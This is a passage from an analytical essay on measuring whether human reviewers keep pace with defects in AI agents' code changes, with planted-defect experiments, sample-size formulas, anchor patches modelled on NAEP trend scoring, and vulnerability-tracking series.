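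A defect's position also affects whether reviewers find it. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports an experiment with 106 participants, 72 of them practitioners, in which the researchers changed only the order of the files. Reviewers were considerably more likely to find a bug in a file they saw early. Reviewers may therefore miss a defect in the last file of a long agent-written change more often than the same defect in the first file.

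Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, showed some of their 85 participants other reviewers' comments before they began, which helped them find particular types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. The research magazine Horizons describes an experiment at the University of Zurich in which checklists made the search for errors more efficient. An experiment that compares detection rates between groups or years has to keep such aids the same.

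These studies used human-written code, and most compared only two or three conditions. They show that detection depends on the size and layout of a change, but they don't provide a curve that anyone could apply to agents' work. Records from real projects give only a rough idea of how often reviewers miss defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of code reviews failed to identify bugs in commits that the reviewers approved.

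### Reviewers who start from an AI review

Reviewers now often see an AI system's comments before they have read the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects defect detection. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs of 75 to 528 lines, and 29 developers carried out 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started without an existing review, a third started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and a third started from a review that named every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but presented it as automated.

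| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review naming every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Problems reported per review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines with comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time, median | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |
| Confidence from 1 to 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews already included 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers who received them added very little. They focused on the lines ChatGPT had commented on. The extra problems they reported were mostly minor, while some serious ones went unnoticed. In one program, for example, the conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16, an error missing from ChatGPT's review.

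The finding of no benefit is imprecise. The standard error in the researchers' statistical model implies that ChatGPT's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a problem. If unaided reviewers find 50% of the problems, reviewers given ChatGPT's review could find anywhere from 33% to 66%. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant either. Only about 14 of the 48 planted problems affected what the program did, and the rest concerned structure, documentation and the like, so the 50% is not a detection rate for hidden defects.

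The same model contains some evidence on program size. The developers did worst on `word-utils` and `stopwatch`, the two longest programs, although only the result for `word-utils` was statistically significant. The odds of detecting a problem in `word-utils` were about 0.13 times those for a short maze generator. If reviewers found 80% of the problems in the maze generator, they would have found about 34% in `word-utils`. Their confidence was also 0.6 points lower for `word-utils`, so they seem to have noticed that they were doing worse, but they did not spend significantly more time on it. These programs differ in more than length, so size may not be the cause.

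How an AI review affects the human reviewer's attention matters more as AI reviewers improve. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 70% of defects and a person working alone finds 50%. If the person reads the code independently, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. If the person follows the AI's comments and finds only one in seven of the defects the AI missed, together they miss about 26%. Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers see the automated review only after finishing their own.

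### OpenAI's critic for AI-written code

Unlike these experiments, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used code that a model had written. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

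Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code. They took a median of about 50 minutes per example and could run the code and consult manuals, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code. The researchers attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to reviewers' lack of knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. They describe the group as representative of their contractors, not the best reviewers available.

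OpenAI also tested reviewers on natural bugs that its contractors had caught in ordinary work. People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. But their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's.

The planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than the natural ones. This is the reverse of the problem in the Mills example and would make the formula overestimate the number of natural faults. However, the natural set included only bugs that somebody had already noticed, so it can't show what the unnoticed ones are like. McAleese and colleagues warn that the planted bugs differ considerably from natural model errors. The code was also short and never spanned several files, so the results don't apply to a pull request from a modern agent.

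AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the best agent caught 47.7% of known bugs with Claude Opus 4.6 and, five months later, 71.9% with Claude Opus 5. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on private company code, which the models cannot have seen in training. It also fell for larger and more varied pull requests, and for bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of the code.

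There is much less evidence on how well people work with these newer systems. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 200 engineers at the Indian healthcare company Tata 1mg, in which an AI assistant shortened reviews, both per pull request and per line. Shorter reviews are an improvement only if reviewers miss no more defects than before, and the reported results cover review time but not missed defects. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at another company marked 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments as resolved, but that figure also excludes any defects the AI reviewer missed.

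Reviewers' impressions of their own work are a poor substitute for testing them with planted defects. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants studied code with or without an AI assistant while researchers measured their mental workload by how fast they reacted to a separate signal. Reactions were 11.2% slower with the assistant and stayed slower during the quiz that followed, when the assistant was no longer available. Participants who had used the assistant did not rate the work as harder, and they did not understand the code any better.

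### The missing experiment on complexity

No published experiment appears to have measured how many known defects people find as AI-written changes become more complex. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026, says its researchers know of no literature on the broader problem of scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) has most of the parts such an experiment needs. The researchers gave 32 practitioners four Python files with planted faults, each about 77 lines long, and allowed up to 10 minutes per file. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. The researchers chose not to measure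 whether participants found the faults, so it is unknown whether the extra attention helped. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) deals with AI-written changes to several files, but its participants helped design a review tool rather than search for known defects.

An experiment that fills the gap could work as follows:

1. Collect wrong changes that agents have actually produced and that passed the tests available at the time. Patches that fail stronger tests, such as the 52 wrong Django patches that earlier researchers confirmed by hand, are one source.
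2. Place each defect in three versions of a change: a small one in a single file, a medium one in several files, and a large one across many files. The defect stays the same and only the surrounding work grows.
3. Add changes of each size that contain no known defect.
4. Give every reviewer changes of all three sizes, but never the same defect twice. Rotate the defects, the order of the changes and the order of the files among reviewers.
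5. Allow 30 minutes for every change and show the same passing tests each time. Don't tell reviewers how many changes are faulty.
6. Record which defects each reviewer names, when they name them, whether they would approve the change, and how confident they are.

The agent failures in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) would suit the first step, provided they also pass ordinary tests. In one, an agent had to stop ordinary users from creating a reserved tag named `locked`, and it assumed that comparing the exact text would be enough. The program converts tags to lower case before storing them, so a user could still create the reserved tag by typing `LOCKED`. The new code looks reasonable on its own, and a reviewer has to know how another part of the program handles tags to see the fault. The researchers traced 127 of 188 failed runs to at least one false claim of this sort in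 the agent's reasoning.

Someone has to confirm that each defect is real. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 62.4%. Without a failing test or another concrete counterexample, a reviewer who seems to have missed a defect may reasonably disagree that it is one.

The times from the sixth step would give detection as a function of both complexity and review time. As a simple illustration, suppose a reviewer is equally likely to come across the defect in each minute, and that this chance is halved when the change is twice as long. The detection rate for a change of *L* lines after *t* minutes is then

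1 − e^(−*kt*/*L*),

where *k* depends on the reviewer and the kind of defect. If a reviewer finds 60% of defects in 100-line changes within 30 minutes, the formula gives these rates:

| Lines changed | Found in 30 minutes | Found in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 84% |
| 200 | 37% | 60% |
| 400 | 20% | 37% |

Under this model, reviewers can keep the detection rate at 60% only if they spend time in proportion to the length of the change. Real reviews probably differ from the model. Earlier eye-tracking studies found that reviewers who hurried their first read-through took longer to find defects, so a short time limit may lower the detection rate more than the model predicts. Reviewers may also be unable to find defects that depend on distant code, no matter how long they look at the changed lines.

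The experiment would also have to be larger than most earlier ones. Tufano and colleagues had 24 reviews in each condition. If each review had contained one planted defect, chance could have produced a difference of about 28 percentage points between two conditions. Sixty reviewers who each see two faulty changes of every size would provide 120 observations per size and reduce that margin to about 13 points. If each reviewer spent thirty minutes on each of six faulty and three clean changes, the reviews would take four and a half hours per person, or 270 hours in all.

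### Repeating the experiment every year

Repeating the experiment every year with the same time limit would show whether reviewers catch a larger or smaller share of the defects in agents' work. Each year's experiment would need two sets of defects. A private set that stays the same would show changes in the reviewers and their tools, and a set taken from the latest models' failures would show changes in the defects. The invented detection rates below start at 60% on both sets in the first year and show how the results could differ after that.

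| Second-year result | Fixed set | Current set | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | Agents' defects have become harder to see |
| B | 45% | 45% | Reviewers have become worse at finding defects |
| C | 75% | 60% | Reviewers have improved, and the defects have become harder to see |

Researchers would need to recruit new reviewers with similar experience each year, because earlier participants might remember the fixed set. They would also have to run the test with and without AI assistance, because a better AI reviewer could otherwise hide a decline in what people find by themselves. To turn the detection rate into an escape rate at a fixed review time, they would still need to know how many of the agents' changes contain a defect, which they cannot learn from a planted sample.

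The current set of planted defects needs renewing because the faults typical of models change over time. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared more than 500,000 samples and found that code from three language models had more unused constructs, leftover debugging code and high-risk security flaws than human code, while the human code was more complex and harder to maintain. Planted faults that imitate human mistakes would therefore have represented those models' code poorly, and faults typical of those models may not match the ones today's agents make.

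A hypothetical example shows how large an error this can cause. Suppose reviewers always catch 90% of undefined names and 30% of misunderstood requirements. In the first year, 70% of agents' defects are undefined names and the rest are misunderstood requirements, so reviewers catch 72% of all defects. Two years later, agents rarely leave names undefined, and 80% of their defects are misunderstood requirements, so reviewers catch 42%. Reviewers would still catch 72% of the defects in a planted set that kept the original mix, even though the share of agents' defects they miss has risen from 28% to 58%.

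The accuracy of automated checkers can also depend on the kind of code they check. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a test of nine methods for recognising wrong patches, using 1,988 patches from a repair tool called PraPR. Methods that compared patches for similarity or had learned from earlier examples did worse on this new kind of patch. AI reviewers can be just as sensitive to the kind of fault. In small experiments with planted bugs in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), their detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much specialist knowledge a bug required. One function used the wrong method to interpolate interest rates, and in all five reviews the AI reviewer objected to an assumption about sorting but declared the calculation correct.

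## Which signals would show the gap growing or shrinking

Planted defects show what reviewers miss, but not how many of the agents' changes are defective. The other methods also have blind spots, most of which can distort a trend.

| Method | What counts as success | What it takes as the truth | Defects it cannot see | Likely bias in its trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers review passing patches (METR) | The maintainer would merge the patch | The maintainer's judgment | Faults the maintainer overlooks | Either way, if standards shift |
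| Stronger tests on archived patches (*SWE-ABS*) | The patch also passes the new tests | The golden patch's behaviour | Faults on inputs nobody tested | Towards shrinkage, if later models make new kinds of mistakes or train on the tests |
| Audits of benchmark tasks (OpenAI) | The task is fair and the model has not memorised it | The auditors' reading of the task | Faults in individual patches | Either way, depending on what models memorise |
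| Fixed lists of requirements (FrontierCode, SWE-Gate) | The patch meets every requirement | A list that experts wrote in advance | Faults nobody listed | Towards shrinkage, if models learn the requirements |
| Merge records | The project merges the change | The project's decision | Faults in merged code | Towards shrinkage, if review gets lighter |
| Histories of AI commits | No warning or later repair | Checking tools and later fixes | Faults nobody has found | Towards shrinkage for young code, towards growth if people search harder |
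| Before-and-after studies | No more warnings, reverts or fixes than expected | The comparison group's record | Faults that nobody notices or reverts | Towards shrinkage, if people notice fewer faults |
| Agents on their own earlier code | The next task succeeds as often as on developers' code | Hidden tests | Faults the next task does not touch | Towards shrinkage, if newer models work around their own faults |
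| Planted defects | The reviewer names the defect | The known position of the fault | Kinds of fault nobody planted | Towards shrinkage, if agents' real faults become harder to see than the planted ones |

In six of the nine rows, the likely bias makes the gap appear to shrink. Some of these methods rely on tests, requirements or faults chosen in the past, which newer agents can learn or outgrow. Others count only defects that somebody notices. An apparent narrowing therefore needs more corroboration than an apparent widening.

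### How many patches a trend needs

Suppose reviewers judge *n* patches from each of two models and accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂. The number of patches per model needed to detect a difference of *δ* is

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *δ*².

The first *z* is 1.96 if the study accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist. The second is 0.84 if it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% power. The squared sum is 7.85. With merge rates near 50%, the part in square brackets is about 0.5, so

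*n* = 3.92/*δ*², or *δ* = √(3.92/*n*).

METR had about 60 passing patches from each of its three newest models. With samples that size, a study can reliably tell two models apart only if they differ by at least about 26 percentage points.

| Difference to detect | Patches per year | Review hours per year, at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 26 points | about 60 | 30 |
| 20 points | 98 | 49 |
| 10 points | 392 | 196 |
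| 5 points | 1,570 | 785 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 2,180 |

Detecting a small difference in the rate of a rare event requires an even larger sample. To distinguish an escape rate of 6% from one of 5%, a study would have to follow about 8,200 code changes from each year.

Giving both models the same tasks lowers these numbers, because some tasks are hard for every model and that variation cancels out. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks, the formula becomes

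*n* = 3.92 × (1 − *r*)/*δ*².

If two models' results on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.5, a study needs 785 tasks instead of 1,570 to detect a 5-point difference between them. If reviewers see only patches that passed the tests, this reduction applies only to tasks that both models passed. Kotawala warns in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that a common shortcut for this calculation gives only half the required number of tasks when two models perform similarly.

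Making several attempts at each task also makes smaller differences detectable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation between tasks from the variation between attempts at the same task. In his example with 198 tasks, making ten attempts per task instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Grading the extra attempts takes little work when tests do it, but human reviewers would have to do ten times as many reviews.

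### Repeated tasks and shared reviewers

Ten patches for the same task carry less information than ten patches for different tasks. A study that treats patches for the same task as independent will underestimate its uncertainty. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

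The usual correction multiplies the required sample by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of patches per task and *ρ* measures how similar the results for one task are. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each of its 36 tasks 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At the upper end, 13 runs of a task were worth little more than one.

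The same formula applies to reviewers, with *m* as the number of patches per reviewer. Suppose 20 reviewers judge 1,570 patches one year and 20 different reviewers judge as many the next. If *ρ* is only 0.05, the design effect is about 4.9, and the smallest detectable difference rises from 5 points to 11. Adding patches would barely help, because with 20 reviewers a year the smallest detectable difference cannot fall below about 10 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take at least 79 reviewers a year.

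Differences in reviewers' strictness largely cancel out if every reviewer judges patches from both models, as METR's maintainers did, because a strict reviewer is then strict with both. *How Many Raters Do You Need?* finds that comparing two similar models takes more human raters than studies typically use.

The number of models also limits how small a trend a study can detect. Suppose models from the same year typically differ from that year's average by 5 points (one standard deviation). With five models a year, a study could not reliably detect a change of less than about 9 points, even with unlimited patches. METR's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty.

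A series that compares many models will also produce false alarms. Ten models form 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two pairs would appear to differ even if all ten models were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for the number of comparisons and can calculate the required sample size when two models tend to fail on the same items.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *New Report*, which gives statistical guidance on model evaluations. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second, because the second has added uncertainty from which questions happened to be chosen. A claim that AI-written code is getting better or worse is about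 performance in general, like the second measure.

NIST leaves the choice of method to the evaluator but calls mixed models promising. These estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows how this approach extends Miller's comparison of two AI models to several. For code review, a mixed model could include a separate term for each reviewer's strictness.

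### Keeping the yardstick fixed

School testing has had the same difficulty for decades. Ho, who studies educational measurement, describes it as a paradox. Measuring change requires keeping the measure constant, but a constant measure gradually stops matching what students are learning.

Changing how a trend is measured can distort it. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks what US pupils know, reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to fall implausibly far between 1984 and 1986. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, explains that changes in the testing procedure caused the decline. The programme then split into a main assessment that could change and a trend assessment that kept the old booklets and procedures.

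Human graders' standards can drift too, so NAEP uses what it calls trend scoring. NAEP says it gives current scorers a pool of answers from an earlier assessment and compares their scores with the original ones. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers reading answers from 2012 that scorers marked again in 2020.

A series on AI-written code could do the same with anchor patches, which are old patches that reviewers judge again every year, unlabeled and mixed with new ones. For example, reviewers might accept 50% of the 2026 model's patches in 2026. A year later, they might accept 50% of the new model's patches but only 42% of the 2026 patches. The acceptance rate for new patches would be unchanged, but by the 2027 standard the new model's patches would be 8 points better.

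The anchor sample has to be large. If reviewers judge 1,570 new patches and only 200 old ones, the smallest detectable difference between the two groups is about 10.5 points. A small anchor sample can reveal a big shift in standards but cannot correct for it precisely.

NCES, the agency that runs the school assessment, also limits how far scores may drift. On questions worth two or three points, agreement between old and new scores should be within 8 percent of the earlier scorers' agreement with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, should be above 0.7. If reviewers accept half of all patches, a kappa of 0.7 means that the old and new decisions agree on 85% of them. Merge decisions may not be that consistent. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the golden patches their projects had once merged. That sample contained no originally rejected patches, however,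 so the 68% and 85% are not strictly comparable.

The defects in anchor patches can become easier to spot even though the code stays the same. Kolen cites a test question about acid rain that became easier over the years, presumably because the news covered the subject and not because pupils knew more science. Similarly, a reviewer who has since read about a defect will recognise it in an old patch. The old patches would then look worse than they did in their own year, and the new model would appear to have improved. Using defects that projects have never made public would avoid this.

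A yearly series could combine these precautions as follows:

1. Collect fresh tasks that are newer than the training data of every model in the comparison. Run this year's and last year's models on them with the same scaffold, so that the models share tasks without having memorised the fixes.
2. Freeze every patch together with its repository, tests and software environment, so that later researchers can grade it again.
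3. Give every reviewer new patches, last year's patches and anchor patches in random order, with the same time limit for each.
4. Record every reason for a rejection and report functional failures apart from style.
5. When a procedure has to change, run the old and new versions side by side for one year.

The first step compares only neighbouring years, so measuring a longer trend means adding several comparisons together, and their errors accumulate. After four yearly comparisons of equal size, the uncertainty is twice that of a single comparison.

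The fourth step matters because METR's maintainers gave only the main reason for each rejection. Suppose maintainers reject 60% of passing patches one year, 40% for style and 20% for functional failures. The next year they reject 50%, with 25% for each reason. Total rejections have fallen by 10 points, but rejections for functional failures have risen by 5. Recording every reason would show whether some patches rejected mainly for style in the first year also had functional failures, which could explain part of the rise.

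The school assessment took the fifth step in 1982, 1984 and 1986, when it tested separate "bridge samples" under conditions similar to the old ones. When NCES has no such link, it reports a break in the series. For example, it doesn't compare the 2011 writing test, the first that pupils took on a computer, with earlier years. FrontierCode's change to version 1.1 also warranted a break in the series.

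### What growth and shrinkage would look like

Three measurements together would make a strong case that the gap is growing:

- Reviewers reject a larger share of test-passing patches for functional failures, while the tests stay the same.
- The escape rate rises among changes of the same age, with the same effort spent on searching for defects.
- Reviewers find fewer planted defects in a fixed review time.

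The opposite result on all three signals would indicate that the gap is shrinking, but no single signal is enough. Functional rejections, for example, rise both when agents write worse code and when reviewers get better at finding faults.

Combining the first and third measurements separates these causes. Let *d* be the share of test-passing changes that contain a defect, and *h* the share of planted defects that reviewers find. If each defective change has one defect, if reviewers find real and planted defects equally often, and if they wrongly reject no sound changes, then

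functional rejections = *d* × *h* and escape rate = *d* × (1 − *h*).

Dividing the functional rejections by *h* therefore gives *d*. The escape rate here applies when developers repair the rejected changes before merging them. The numbers below are invented.

| | Functional rejections | Planted defects found | Changes with a defect, calculated | Escape rate, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14% | 70% | 20% | 6% |
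| Growth | 18% | 60% | 30% | 12% |
| Shrinkage | 8% | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Same rejections, weaker review | 14% | 50% | 28% | 14% |
| More rejections, better review | 18% | 90% | 20% | 2% |

In the fourth row, the share of functional rejections is unchanged, but the escape rate has more than doubled. In the last row, rejections have risen although the code is no worse. The gap after testing alone is still 20 points, and the gap after review has fallen from 6 points to 2.

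The accuracy of these calculations depends on the planted defects. If the 70% comes from 120 observations, the true figure could be anywhere from 62% to 78% by chance alone, which puts the share of defective changes between 18% and 23%. A larger error arises if the planted defects are easier to find than the real ones. If the escape rate from repositories rises while the calculated rate falls, the planted defects have probably stopped resembling the agents' real mistakes.

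### Mixed patterns

In real data, the signals will often conflict. For example, merge rates may rise while review time falls, which suggests lighter review more than better code. To check, researchers could repeat the planted-defect experiment at the new, shorter review time. If reviewers find as many defects as before, they have become more efficient. If they find fewer, some of the additional merges probably contain faulty code.

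Time to merge is an ambiguous signal because the median can fall when fewer agent pull requests get any review, even if reviewers spend as long as ever on the rest. In the data behind *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 57.7% of merged agent pull requests had merged within six minutes, while the median for those with a review or comment was 2.2 hours.

A flat merge rate is also hard to interpret. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed developers while their access to Claude Fable 5 changed. The share of their pull requests that named the model fell from 82% to under 1%, then rose to about 30%, while their merge rate stayed flat. In the study's data on six model upgrades, developers who switched had already been merging 94.5% of their pull requests within a week, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. Developers merged almost all of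 these pull requests themselves. A merge rate like this would probably stay flat whether the hidden-defect gap doubled or halved.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' merge rates rose over time for work such as implementing functions and user interfaces, fell in several other categories, and stayed about the same for typos and type checking. A merge rate pooled across all tasks can therefore change just because developers give agents different work.

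Defects per change may fall while total defects rise, as in the example of the company whose agents tripled their output. The gap still counts as narrower, but a series should also report the total, because teams need it to plan how many people to assign to repairs.

If a project merges fewer but much larger changes, defects per change can rise while the total number of defects falls. Measuring defects per thousand changed lines would help show whether the code got worse or each change just contained more of it.

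METR's reviews and the regrading in *SWE-ABS* both suggest that the gap per attempted task can widen even if passing patches stay equally reliable. A time series should therefore include the hidden-defect rate both per attempted task and per passing patch.

### Existing series and plans

No organisation appears to publish all three measurements every year. The closest thing to a running count of escaped defects is Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which covers only security faults. It searches public security advisories for vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. It found 78 between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them of high or critical severity. A researcher on the project says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that nobody had tracked such vulnerabilities before it started.

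InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly number of disclosed vulnerabilities in AI-generated code rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. These counts don't show that the gap grew nearly sixfold, because they aren't adjusted for the amount of AI-written code. They are also grouped by month of disclosure, so they rise when people search harder for vulnerabilities.

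They also depend on whether developers leave traces of AI use in their code. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the project calls the count a lower bound. The AI assistant OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but the project could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them. Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times the number detected. If developers start keeping or removing these traces more often, the count will change even with no change in the code itself.

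NIST may be better placed to run a full series. It has listed valid ways to measure AI improvement over time among the needs of AI evaluators. It has also started a programme of independent evaluations on data model developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Such a programme could keep the tasks, anchor patches and planted defects private for years, though it would still have to recruit and pay the reviewers.
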